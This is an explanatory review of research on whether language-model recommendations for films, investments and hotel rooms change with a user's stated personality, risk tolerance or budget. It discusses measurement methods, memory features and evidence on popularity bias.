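# Do Language Models' Recommendations Change as a User's Stated Personality Predicts?

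## What it means for a recommendation to match a stated personality

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, recommend films, hotels, books and much else. People who ask for recommendations often mention something about themselves, such as that they are introverted or dislike risk. Fitting the answer to the person is usually called personalization. Establishing whether models do this is harder than it looks, partly because "the recommendations match my personality" can mean several different things.

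Suppose three users ask a model for films. The first types only "Recommend 15 films." The second types "I am an introvert. Recommend 15 films." The third types "I like slow, quiet dramas. Recommend 15 films." The model's answer to the first request is the baseline, which is what it recommends when it has no information about the user. The extra sentence in the other two requests is a user description, which is text in the prompt that states the user's personality traits, preferences or circumstances. "I am an introvert" is a trait label, which only names a trait. "I like slow, quiet dramas" is a preference statement, which states what the user likes or dislikes.

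A model given a stated preference only has to find films that fit it, but a model given a trait such as introversion must first infer the user's taste in films. That inference can be wrong even if the model takes full account of the trait, since plenty of introverts love loud action films and the known links between traits and tastes are averages over many people. The result is also harder to check, because anyone can count the quiet dramas on a list, but judging whether the list suits an introvert requires a theory of what introverts watch.

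Published prompts sometimes combine a trait label with a stated preference. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek with a neutral prompt that asks for 15 "popular" films or pieces of music "suitable for a general audience". Its example of a personality prompt begins "I am an introverted movie lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories". The second prompt adds both a trait label and a preference, and drops the request for popular items. If the lists differ, the preference alone could account for the whole change, as could dropping "popular", so the difference would not show that the word "introverted" had any effect.

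Much of this research takes its traits from the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas and art, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and neuroticism covers proneness to worry and low mood. Each trait is a scale on which everybody has a position, so "introvert" means someone towards the low end of extraversion. A full profile gives a position on all five scales, which Sah writes as five values between 0 and 1, while a trait label gives only a rough position on one. Some of what people say about themselves also falls outside the model. For example, "I dislike risk" is not a Big Five trait, and it matters far more for recommending investments and holidays than for recommending films.

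### A description of the user, or a role for the model

The prompt "You are an introvert" gives a model an assigned role to act out, whereas "I am an introvert" describes the user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on both uses of a persona, the character sketch in the prompt. It calls the work role-playing when the persona belongs to the model and personalization when it belongs to the user. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) had already made the same distinction, between prompts such as "You are a lawyer" and prompts such as "You are talking to a fireman".

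Results from models that are assigned a personality do not automatically apply to recommendations, where the personality belongs to the user. A model advising an introvert can keep its ordinary manner rather than write as an introvert would, but it has to change which items it recommends. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a recommendation setting. In its experiment, GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there, with either a high level of one Big Five trait or no assigned trait. Another model then rated the traits expressed in its lines. In plain chat, assigning a trait generally raised the rating for that trait, clearly for openness and neuroticism and less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness. In the salesperson role, the profiles for every condition except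 neuroticism were similar. However, the salesperson's customer had no assigned personality, and the ratings covered how the salesperson sounded, not which products it suggested.

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the personality to the customer rather than the recommender. A model plays a person who wants a film, and its prompt includes the words "Your personality is measured as" followed by a profile. This too is an assigned role, because the instruction goes to the model that imitates the customer.

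Grammar alone does not show whether a personality description refers to the user or the model. One of the role prompts in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tells the model to respond in a way that matches the description "I'm agreeable, supportive, compassionate", where "I" refers to the model. Product settings can also mix the two. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, a project's instructions can include both background information and roles for Claude to adopt.

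How much the framing matters in practice is an open question. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) hypothesizes that answering *as* a person and answering *about* a person trigger different narratives, and so different portrayals. In one small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a model's internal representation of the user's words stayed much the same whichever persona the model was using for its own replies. That would fit with a model that handles "who the user is" and "who I am playing" separately, though one small experiment is weak evidence. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) calls prompts of the form "The user is a concerned mother" understudied compared with prompts of the form "You are a concerned mother", and nobody appears to have compared the two framings on the same recommendation request. For now, studies that assign the model a role can supply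 methods, but only indirect evidence about user descriptions.

### Where the descriptions come from

In an experiment the researcher types the description, but in everyday use the user may either type it or have saved it earlier. Custom instructions are text that a user saves once and ChatGPT then applies to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on the larger paid ones. For developers who want a similar effect, OpenAI recommends the system message, which holds standing instructions that take precedence over what the user types. Where the description appears may affect the model's response. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic information in either the system message or the user's message, and the models' descriptions of people and their rankings in allocation tasks differed between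 the two. Personality descriptions may not behave the same way, but a test with typed descriptions may not predict the effects of saved ones.

Users have the least control over information that reaches a model through memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, library files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it selects what seems relevant to each response. Google added a similar feature to Gemini in January 2026. Such systems can build a description that the user never wrote, and it can be wrong. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there only because their son plays.

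*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what these stored descriptions contain. It uses the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under EU data protection law and then donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, spread over 65 of the 80 users. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. About 52% held psychological information, and 73% of those recorded what the researchers class as desires (preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals). Desires therefore appear in roughly 38% of all entries.

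None of the study's seven categories, which come from research on how people understand other minds, is for personality traits, so the 52% is not the share of ChatGPT's memories that describe the user's personality. A note such as "user is introverted" would most naturally fall under beliefs, which include a person's self-concept, and beliefs appear in only 11% of the psychological entries. Dash and colleagues argue that goals and motives are more useful to a chatbot than broad traits. In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which presents the 2026 version of memory, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for a user who enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and would rather have a quiet dinner than a crowded bar. These are all statements of preference. Experiments with bare trait labels therefore test something that people do type but that, judging from this sample, is a small part of what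 ChatGPT stores.

Stored entries can also overstate what the user said. One user in the sample asked for bands like Nirvana, and the stored entry was that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user had not said so, and later music recommendations could be based on it.

Memory also makes it harder to get a baseline. When a user types "Recommend 15 films" into an account with memory switched on, the response may still draw on stored information about them. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves out memories and custom instructions, but users can choose this option only before the conversation starts. Gemini users can regenerate a response without personalization.

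### Four claims that sound like one

Given a clean baseline, a sound design changes only the personality description. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023) set the pattern with users' sensitive attributes. It collects the model's list for a neutral request, inserts one attribute into that same request, and compares the two lists. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) applies a stricter version that keeps the user's history, the instruction, the template, the catalogue of items and the text-generation settings fixed. If the model picks words partly at random, both requests use the same random draws.

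Both works compare the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity runs from 0, when two lists share no items, to 1, when they contain the same items. Two lists of 15 films that share 10 contain 20 different films between them, so they score 10/20, or 0.5, even though two thirds of each list is the same. If they share 8, the score is 8/22, or about 0.36.

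Imagine that the introvert's list and the baseline list score 0.36. Someone who reports that "the model adapts to personality" on the strength of this could be making any of four claims:

1. The list changed.
2. The list changed by more than rerun variation, the differences that appear when the identical prompt is repeated.
3. The list changed towards the items that the stated trait predicts, which is a directional match.
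4. The description changed the choices it bears on and left unrelated choices alone, which is selectivity.

By itself, a score of 0.36 shows only that the list changed. If two runs of the request without the personality description also share only 8 films, the word "introvert" may have had no effect. If such runs typically share 13 films (a score of 13/17, or about 0.76), the description very probably affected the list.

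Jaccard similarity shows how much a list changed, but not in which direction. If the description replaces seven of 15 films, the score is 0.36 whether the new films are chamber dramas or car-chase films. To claim a directional match, a researcher has to decide beforehand which films count as a match for an introvert. The measure can also miss a real effect. It ignores order, so the score stays at 1 if the description moves a quiet drama from fifteenth place to first. If the description replaces just one film in 15, always with a quieter one, the score is 14/16, or 0.875, which looks like noise in any single pair of lists. The effect becomes visible only over many runs.

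Testing selectivity requires a different request, one to which the description is irrelevant. Google's engineers call a failure of selectivity "tunnel vision" (Venkatachary, 2026). *Building Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia, and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Another user, who has a marathon coming up, asks which socks to buy and sees only running socks. The coffee itinerary would pass any test of direction because it moved towards the user's known taste, but it is a poor plan for a trip to Australia. Deciding what a description is relevant to takes judgement, and for trait labels that judgement is often contestable. Introversion has little to do with choosing a laptop and something to do with choosing a holiday, but people will disagree about how much it matters in choosing a career.

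None of the four claims is about whether the user will enjoy the films. An introvert's list can change in the predicted direction and still disappoint them.

There are three competing views of what models do with a user description. The first is that the model works out what such a person would want and recommends accordingly. The second is that it recommends much the same popular items whatever users write about themselves. The third is that the recommendations do change, but because of stereotypes and single cues, so that one word such as "introvert" brings in whatever the model's training data associates with it, whether or not the rest of the description or the request calls for it.

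## The case that recommendations follow the description

It is easiest to test whether a model recommends what the described person would want when nobody disputes what that is. Someone who dislikes risk should hold fewer stocks than someone who enjoys it, because stocks earn more than bonds or cash on average but lose more in a bad year. Someone on a tight budget should get the cheaper hotel room. Judging film recommendations, by contrast, requires a theory of what introverts watch. The share of a person's savings in stocks is also a better measure than a list of films, because it can only go up or down.

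### Risk labels and an investor questionnaire

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models a seven-question investor questionnaire from the US broker Charles Schwab. Two questions ask how long the money will stay invested and produce a time-horizon score. The other five produce a risk score, and cover investment knowledge, willingness to take risks, investments owned, reaction to a loss and acceptable outcomes. The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor." In the other conditions a different first line gave the investor a trait, as in "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times per condition, starting a new conversation each time. These are the average risk scores:

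| Model | Default | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.68 | 11.42 | 21.73 | 38.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.00 | 9.70 | 17.90 | 34.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.68 | 8.95 | 21.83 | 38.53 |

The label "risk-averse" lowered the default score by 10 to 13 points and "risk-seeking" raised it by 14 to 19, while "risk-neutral" kept it within three points. Variation between reruns cannot explain differences this large. Gemini gave practically the same answers in all 100 default runs. GPT-4o varied the most, but its answers still differed significantly across the three labels on all five risk questions.

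This is indirect evidence about user descriptions. The label describes an investor the model is told to play, not one it is advising, and the outcome is a set of questionnaire answers rather than a recommendation. One question is directly about the investor's willingness to take risks, so a model that has just read "risk-averse" only has to repeat it. The three models also date from 2024.

The risk label also changed some models' time-horizon scores. Gemini's score was 18 by default and for the risk-averse and risk-neutral investors, but 10 for the risk-seeking one. GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer horizon (17.78) than the risk-averse one (12.31), and Llama's score hardly changed. A person's appetite for risk does not determine when they will need the money. The questionnaire also treats a longer horizon as a reason for a more aggressive portfolio, so Gemini's lower score partly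 offsets the effect of the risk-seeking label.

### Advice to a described investor

Other researchers keep the model as the adviser and describe a client to it. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected the client's risk tolerance but varied little with the investment horizon. In a larger follow-up, *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. The models generally took the important characteristics into account when setting a portfolio's risk. Larger models were more sensitive to the profile than smaller ones, so a test on a small model may understate how much the leading chatbots adapt their advice to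 the user.

The cleanest evidence comes from *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026). It used 800 real households from a US survey that had asked the same people about their willingness to take financial risks in both 2007 and 2009. Respondents chose one of four statements, ranging from taking "substantial financial risks" to being unwilling to take any. The study gave seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each household's age, education, income and wealth along with one of its two answers, and asked what percentage of its financial assets it should hold in stocks. Only the answer changed between prompts for the same household.

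For households whose answer had changed, the recommended stock share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when Bakshi and colleagues sent an identical prompt twice. The share also moved in the right direction, with each step towards more risk adding 19.5 to 28.5 points. They then described each of 100 other households at every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point on the scale raised the stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 points, and the increase was nearly linear through the middle of the scale. Clients at 10 got 48 to 72 points more in stocks than the same clients at 0. This graded response is hard to explain if a model merely keeps one portfolio for "cautious" and another for "bold".

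The main prompt lists the client's details, whereas people who type into a chatbot write "I". Rewriting the profile in the first person made little difference. Across that rewording and two others, no model's average change moved by more than 2.5 points. The design has no baseline in this report's sense, because every prompt contained some answer to the risk question. It shows that different descriptions lead to different advice, but not how much either piece of advice differs from what the client would get by saying nothing about risk.

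Another test helps show whether the models respond to what the client means or only to the words of the latest answer. Bakshi and colleagues showed the models a client's earlier answer and a new one a single step away. When the models advised immediately, they followed the new answer and moved the stock share by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the share ended up only 1.9 points from where it had been before. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models moved the share at least as far as they had without asking. The scripted replies were unusually clear, so this is a best case. Still, a model that reacted only to the latest risk answer would have given both clients the same advice.

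This does not make the advice good. In the US survey, 41% of households chose a different statement two years later, so the answer that shapes the portfolio is unstable, and Bakshi and colleagues argue that the models react to it more strongly than its reliability justifies. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended that every client who answered 0 hold no stocks, regardless of age or wealth. At that end of the scale, they followed one line of the description and ignored the rest. Ross and Lo (2026) report the same pattern for investment advice more generally in *One Size Fits None*. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which puts the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, also finds that they ignore the household's balance sheet even when the prompt states it. The claim that models follow the description is therefore well supported for stated attitudes to risk, but much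 less so for anything else a client might mention.

### What people write for themselves

The profiles researchers write are tidier than the requests people type. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing. Risk preferences came up in 40% of the investing requests. GPT-5.2 answered the requests, and a smaller model converted its advice into amounts of money. The researchers then simulated whole financial lives, giving each simulated person a request chosen at random from those written by respondents of similar age, income and employment status. This let them compare the advice that similar people received when their requests differed.

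When a request mentioned risk preferences, the recommended equity share (the part of the person's wealth in stocks) was 2.1 points lower and the saving rate 0.4 points higher. The 2.1-point difference is not directly comparable to the swings of 24 to 35 points in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, because Choukhmane and colleagues searched the requests for keywords, which show that the writer mentioned risk but not whether they wanted more or less of it. A request for safe investments and a request for aggressive growth can both count as a mention, and their effects would then largely cancel out. The lower equity share would fit equally well with a mostly cautious group of writers or with a model that becomes more cautious whenever anyone mentions risk.

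Other topics have a clearer expected direction. Worries about the wider economy, such as inflation or a recession, went with a saving rate about 4 points higher and an equity share 2 points lower, which in theory suits people facing more uncertainty. Mentions of financial hardship went with a saving rate about 10 points lower, as expected for people who need their money now.

Choukhmane and colleagues also tested bare labels by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. Requests written by women and labelled as such received about 1.5 points less in diversified stock funds than requests written by men and labelled as such. The label accounted for a third of that gap, or about half a point, and what men and women had written accounted for the rest. Labels such as "I am Black" or "I am White" left the recommendations essentially unchanged. The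 comparison with the risk results is loose because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that some "I am" statements affect GPT-5.2's recommendations more than others.

### Hotel rooms for a student and a business traveller

Budget is the other case where the expected change is obvious. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, 240 times per condition. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to a hotel club, minibar, a guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price. The baseline prompt said nothing about the user. Another prompt described a student on a leisure trip who wants to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", and another described a business traveller who wants a comfortable stay and whose company pays for everything.

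From each set of choices the researchers estimated a willingness to pay, the extra price at which a feature stops being worth it. They fitted a standard statistical model of choice, which gives every feature $k$ a coefficient $\beta_k$ for how strongly it attracts the chooser, and compared that with the coefficient for price:

$$\text{WTP}_k = \frac{\beta_k / \sigma_k}{|\beta_{\text{price}}| / \sigma_{\text{price}}}$$

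Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a feature across the rooms, and dividing by it converts the result back into Hong Kong dollars. The table below gives the values for access to the hotel club. The last row comes from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and its student column gives the value for leisure guests.

| Chooser | No description | Budget student | Business traveller |
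|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | no estimate | 92,562 |
| Hotel guests | 437 | 411 | 513 |

Both descriptions moved every model in the expected direction. Gemini has no estimate for the student because it chose the cheapest room every time, which left no way to measure the effect of anything but price. GPT-4o and Llama chose the cheapest room in more than 95% of cases. Taken literally, Llama's negative value would mean that the student would pay to be kept out of the club, but Reusens and colleagues treat such values as hard to interpret.

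The business figures also need careful reading, because the HK$92,562 that Gemini would supposedly pay for breakfast and cocktails is far above any premium it was offered. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night, so no choice offered the club at a premium of more than HK$1,600. The formula divides by the weight on price, which falls towards zero when the company pays, so the result becomes very large. The safe reading is that price almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, which is a sensible response to the description.

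It is harder to say whether the models overreacted. Real business guests valued the club only about 25% more than leisure guests did, but an ordinary leisure guest is not a student trying to spend as little as possible. Reusens and colleagues point out that even thrifty travellers may accept a small extra charge for comfort or for a booking they can cancel. But the prices they used varied in steps of HK$400, so none of the models' options carried a small extra charge.

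The wording of the options also matters. When the researchers cut the clause describing what the club offers, Llama's baseline value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, even though the edit added no information about the user. The business description had a much larger effect, raising the value to about five times the baseline.

These descriptions have the same flaw as Sah's example of an introverted film lover, because each pairs a label with a preference. "Student" comes with "budget-friendly" and "business trip" with "comfortable", so the preference alone could explain the whole change in recommendations. Someone who types only "I'm a student" might see a smaller change, or none.

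### Are models more responsive than human advisers?

Human advisers also adjust their advice to the client, so they provide a comparison for the seemingly large change of 30 points. Choukhmane and colleagues cite *From Humans to Algorithms*, a 2026 working paper by Rumpf, Haliassos, Kosyakova and Otter that compares a language model's recommendations with those of professional advisers and lay people. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the model responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as either group did. Choukhmane and colleagues report that its recommendations also varied substantially at random.

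An earlier experiment by the same team suggests why people respond less than models do. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) gave professional and lay advisers randomly assigned descriptions of investors and asked how much each investor should put into risky assets. Both groups responded to the investor's characteristics broadly in line with portfolio theory, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. The default scores from Cho and colleagues show that models have leanings too, but a stated attitude to risk seems to override these more thoroughly than it overrides a human adviser's.

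People's actual holdings are a rougher benchmark. In the US survey data, a household one step higher on the four-statement question held about 10 points more of its financial assets in stocks, other things equal, compared with the 20 to 28 points that the models added. Bakshi and colleagues base no claims on this comparison, because households are slow to change their portfolios and some of the gap may be good advice.

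One result points the other way. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared how professional advisers and language models responded to descriptions of clients. According to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), which covers 190 advisers and nine models, most of the AI set-ups responded less to differences between clients than the advisers did, and most of the models recommended safer portfolios.

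The two findings may be compatible. An adviser that relies heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance and neglects income, age and family can be more sensitive than a human to risk tolerance but less sensitive to the client as a whole. That would fit the neglected balance sheets, but nobody seems to have checked it by running both comparisons on the same clients and models. Until someone does, the claim that models are more responsive than human advisers applies only to risk tolerance.

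### From risk tolerance to introversion

The obvious objection to all of this evidence is that the task is too easy. "Not willing to take any financial risks" comes close to saying how much to put in stocks, and "as budget-friendly as possible" identifies the cheaper room. "I am introverted" does not identify a film, so the model has to infer the user's taste and then drop some of its usual titles on the basis of that inference. Even if every number above is right, an introvert might still get the same 15 films as everybody else.

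Prompts that didn't mention attitude to risk provide part of a reply. Cho and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person with "below average wealth". None of the seven questions is about the investor's wealth, but GPT-4o's risk score fell from 24.68 to 13.18, Gemini's from 20.00 to 8.05 and Llama's from 19.68 to 7.13. For Gemini and Llama, that is a bigger drop than "risk-averse" produced. "Above average wealth" raised all three scores to about 30. The models had inferred an attitude to risk that the prompt didn't state, and they would have to make the same kind of inference from "introverted".

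The stock share that current models recommend also depends on parts of the profile other than the risk answer. In the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, the models recommended 85% in stocks for clients under 40 who rated their willingness to take risks at 10, and 55% for clients aged 60 or over who gave the same rating.

The reply has limits. Poorer people can less afford to lose money, and people who write about investing constantly point this out, whereas the links between introversion and taste in films are weak and rarely written down. It is also unclear whether the wealth result shows understanding. Being less able to bear a loss is different from being timid, and a model that treats poorer people as timid may be applying a stereotype, as the third view would predict.

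Despite those limits, the financial and hotel results narrow the possible explanations if stating a personality doesn't change the recommendations. If an introvert's film list matched the baseline, the cause would more likely be a weak link between introversion and particular films than a model disregarding what users say about themselves. If the weak link is the cause, adding "and I like slow, quiet dramas" to the request should change the list.

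## The case that the model's usual recommendations persist

On the second view, telling a model "I am introverted" may change a few titles on a list of recommended films, but the core of the list remains the well-known films that the model recommends to nearly everyone. Market-leading brands and standard portfolios could persist in the same way. This view relies on two claims. There is good evidence for the first, that models favour popular items when they have no information about the user. The second, that those items stay on the list once the model has a description of the user, has weaker support, and the most relevant experiment is evidence against it.

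### Why popular items would be the default

Language models learn to predict text, and people write far more about famous films than about obscure ones. *The Basic B*** Effect* (Matz, Horton and Goethals, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "A romantic drama that everybody should watch is", which a model is far more likely to finish with *The Notebook* than with the little-known *In Your Eyes*. People also recommend famous films in more contexts, such as for a rainy evening or a first date. The same title can therefore be the most likely answer to many different requests, even from very different people.

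Most companies keep their training data private, which makes this explanation hard to test. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appear in that text, and asked two OLMo models which item in a pair was more popular. The larger model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts, where 1 would mean an identical order.

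That figure probably overstates the link for recommendations. For each type of item, the sample combined the 200 least frequent with the 200 most frequent, and it is easy to rank famous things above obscure ones. Among the 200 most frequent artworks, the correlation was only 0.39. The models were also judging popularity rather than making recommendations.

Models can even choose a wrong answer because it is more familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed and changed only the wrong options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 67.3% right when the wrong options were less famous than the correct answer, and 58.7% when they were more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. However, four smaller open models did slightly better with the famous wrong options. Familiarity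 might matter more in a request for films, which has no correct answer, but multiple-choice questions with correct answers can't show whether it does.

### Choosing for people the model knows something about

Matz and colleagues ran two experiments in which a model chose for someone. The first used data that 1,000 US Facebook users had shared with a research app. GPT-4o saw pairs of pages that the same person followed and had to recommend one. When it knew nothing about the person, the pages it picked were 0.21 standard deviations more popular than those a coin flip would pick. When it had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates, the difference fell to 0.08. This fits the second view well, because the description weakened the preference for popular pages without removing it. But both effects are small, and a coin flip is a poor substitute for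 the user's own choice, since the user may also prefer the more popular page.

The second experiment compared the model's picks with people's real choices. The 348 participants had uploaded their ChatGPT histories, which GPT-5.2 turned into psychological profiles of up to 20 lines. Each participant then picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues: 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini picked the same number of items for each person under four conditions: with no information, with the profile, with the person's own choices from that catalogue, or with both. When it had the person's choices, it had to pick different items. The prompts described the person the model was choosing for, so the experiment tests user descriptions, and the condition with no information is a true baseline.

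Matz and colleagues call a set of choices distinctive if the items are unpopular with the general public. They measured popularity by scores from a film database, the number of ratings on Goodreads and the number of podcast plays, took the median for each set and reversed the sign. They also measured diversity within each set in two ways. One is the average difference in meaning between the items' written descriptions. The other is how evenly the items spread across genres, for which they used normalized entropy:

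$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the chosen items in genre $i$, and $k$ is the number of genres. The result is 0 if every item belongs to the same genre and 1 if the items are spread evenly across the genres. The table gives the results when the model picked all its items at once, in standard deviations above or below a random selection from the catalogue.

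| Who chose, and with what information | Distinctiveness | Difference in meaning | Spread across genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Model, no information | −2.05 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Model, profile | −0.15 | −0.62 | −0.37 |
| Model, person's choices | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.39 |
| Model, both | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.38 |

People favoured popular items somewhat, and the model favoured them much more when it had no information about the person. When given a profile, the model lost almost all of this preference, and its picks were less popular than the person's own. When given the person's choices instead, it picked items slightly more popular than theirs. So the model's usual preference for popular items did not persist in this experiment.

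Only the prompt with the profile told the model to "think carefully" about the person's preferences, but this instruction is unlikely to explain the result. When the model picked items one at a time, the profile prompt did not include it, and the gap was just as large (−0.26 with the profile and −2.20 without).

It is much less certain that "I am introverted" would have a similar effect. The profiles drew on everything the participants had discussed with ChatGPT, so they probably revealed interests as well as traits. The catalogues deliberately mixed mainstream and niche titles and described each one, which let the model match a profile to a film it would never have named without the catalogue. A user who types "Recommend 15 films" supplies no catalogue, so the model has to produce the titles itself, and how often a title appears in the training data should matter more.

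One result suggests that the model's usual recommendations persist to some extent. Matz and colleagues checked whether participants with more unusual tastes received more unusual picks. They found little sign of this when the model had only the profile. A profile seems to make the model's picks less mainstream for everyone, including people who like blockbusters. The link between unusual tastes and unusual picks was much stronger when the model had the person's own choices and picked everything at once.

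The distinctiveness measure also compares each set with the public's tastes, not with other participants' sets. A model that recommended the same dozen obscure podcasts to all 348 people would score highly. The table therefore cannot show how much the participants' sets overlapped.

Relying on the person's own choices also had a drawback. When the model had only these choices and picked one item at a time, it added each pick to the history it used for the next. Its picks were then spread far less evenly across genres than when it chose them all at once (−1.72 compared with −0.39). A list can be based closely on a user's tastes and still be narrower than what the user would choose.

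### How strong is the preference for popular items?

A system has popularity bias when it recommends popular items more than it should. Researchers usually measure this by giving the model a list of things the user liked rather than a description of the user. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The table shows how many users in the data had interacted with the average recommended item.

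| Recommender | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22 | 32 | 6 |
| Most accurate conventional system | 100 | 153 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 102 | 40 |
| Most popular items only | 182 | 348 | 138 |

GPT-4 favoured popular films, music and books, most clearly for films, but it was far from recommending only the most popular items. Its film and music picks were no more popular than those of the best conventional system. Its book picks were much more popular than that system's, but also more accurate.

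An earlier study, *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024), measured the popularity of recommended films against each user's own viewing history, on the grounds that recommending blockbusters to someone who loves them is not a bias. GPT-4 recommended films that were more popular than those the user had watched, but by a smaller margin than the conventional systems did. When instructed to avoid mainstream blockbusters, it recommended films that were less popular than those in the user's history. The hit rate for the top ten also fell from 0.081 to 0.005, though niche films missing from the dataset could not count as hits. A prompt can therefore override the model's default of recommending popular titles, but this prompt referred to popularity directly, which a statement such as "I am introverted" does not do.

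*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) varied the popularity of the candidates in a supplied list and found no strong or consistent preference for popular items. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from the modest effect that the mix of candidates had on the stability of the model's output. Matz and colleagues also supplied lists, each a 150-item catalogue, but their model strongly favoured popular items when it had no information about the user.

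The largest recent measurement comes from *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of representing the tastes of 10,000 users of a streaming platform. One averaged numerical representations of everything the user had watched. In the other, a language model wrote a summary of the user's tastes and a second model converted it into numbers. The same kind of scoring system then ranked about 240,000 items. With the written summaries, each user's top ten was about 4% more varied. But the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten fell by about 80%, and the recommended items were more popular.

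Sabouri and colleagues suggest the same cause as Matz and colleagues, namely that popular items dominate the training text. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not separate the effect of writing the summary from the effect of converting it. The language model also didn't choose any items in their study, so the result is indirect evidence about chatbots.

Matz and colleagues found that a written profile led the model to pick less popular titles than it did with no information about the user. Sabouri and colleagues found that a written profile led to more popular picks than the user's full viewing history did. Both findings can be true, because a short description could easily move a model away from its usual titles more than no information would and still lose much of what makes a person's taste unusual.

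### Do personal characteristics predict too little to matter?

Another argument for the second view is that the usual list might be nearly right for everyone. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Personal characteristics recorded in the datasets, such as age, gender and attitudes, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the judgements, compared with 72% of the variance in how people voted in the 2012 US presidential election. If personality predicts taste in films as weakly as these characteristics predicted the judgements, a model that ignores it would recommend films almost as well as one that uses it.

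These figures describe how much people differ, not how strongly a model responds, so they do not settle what happens to recommendations. A model can respond far more than the differences between people justify, and Hu and Collier thought that some of the Llama 2 models they tested did so. The datasets also contained no personality traits. Finally, everyone who judged a given text was reacting to the same words, and the text alone explained up to about 70% of the variance. Two people who ask for films have no such shared text to make their answers similar.

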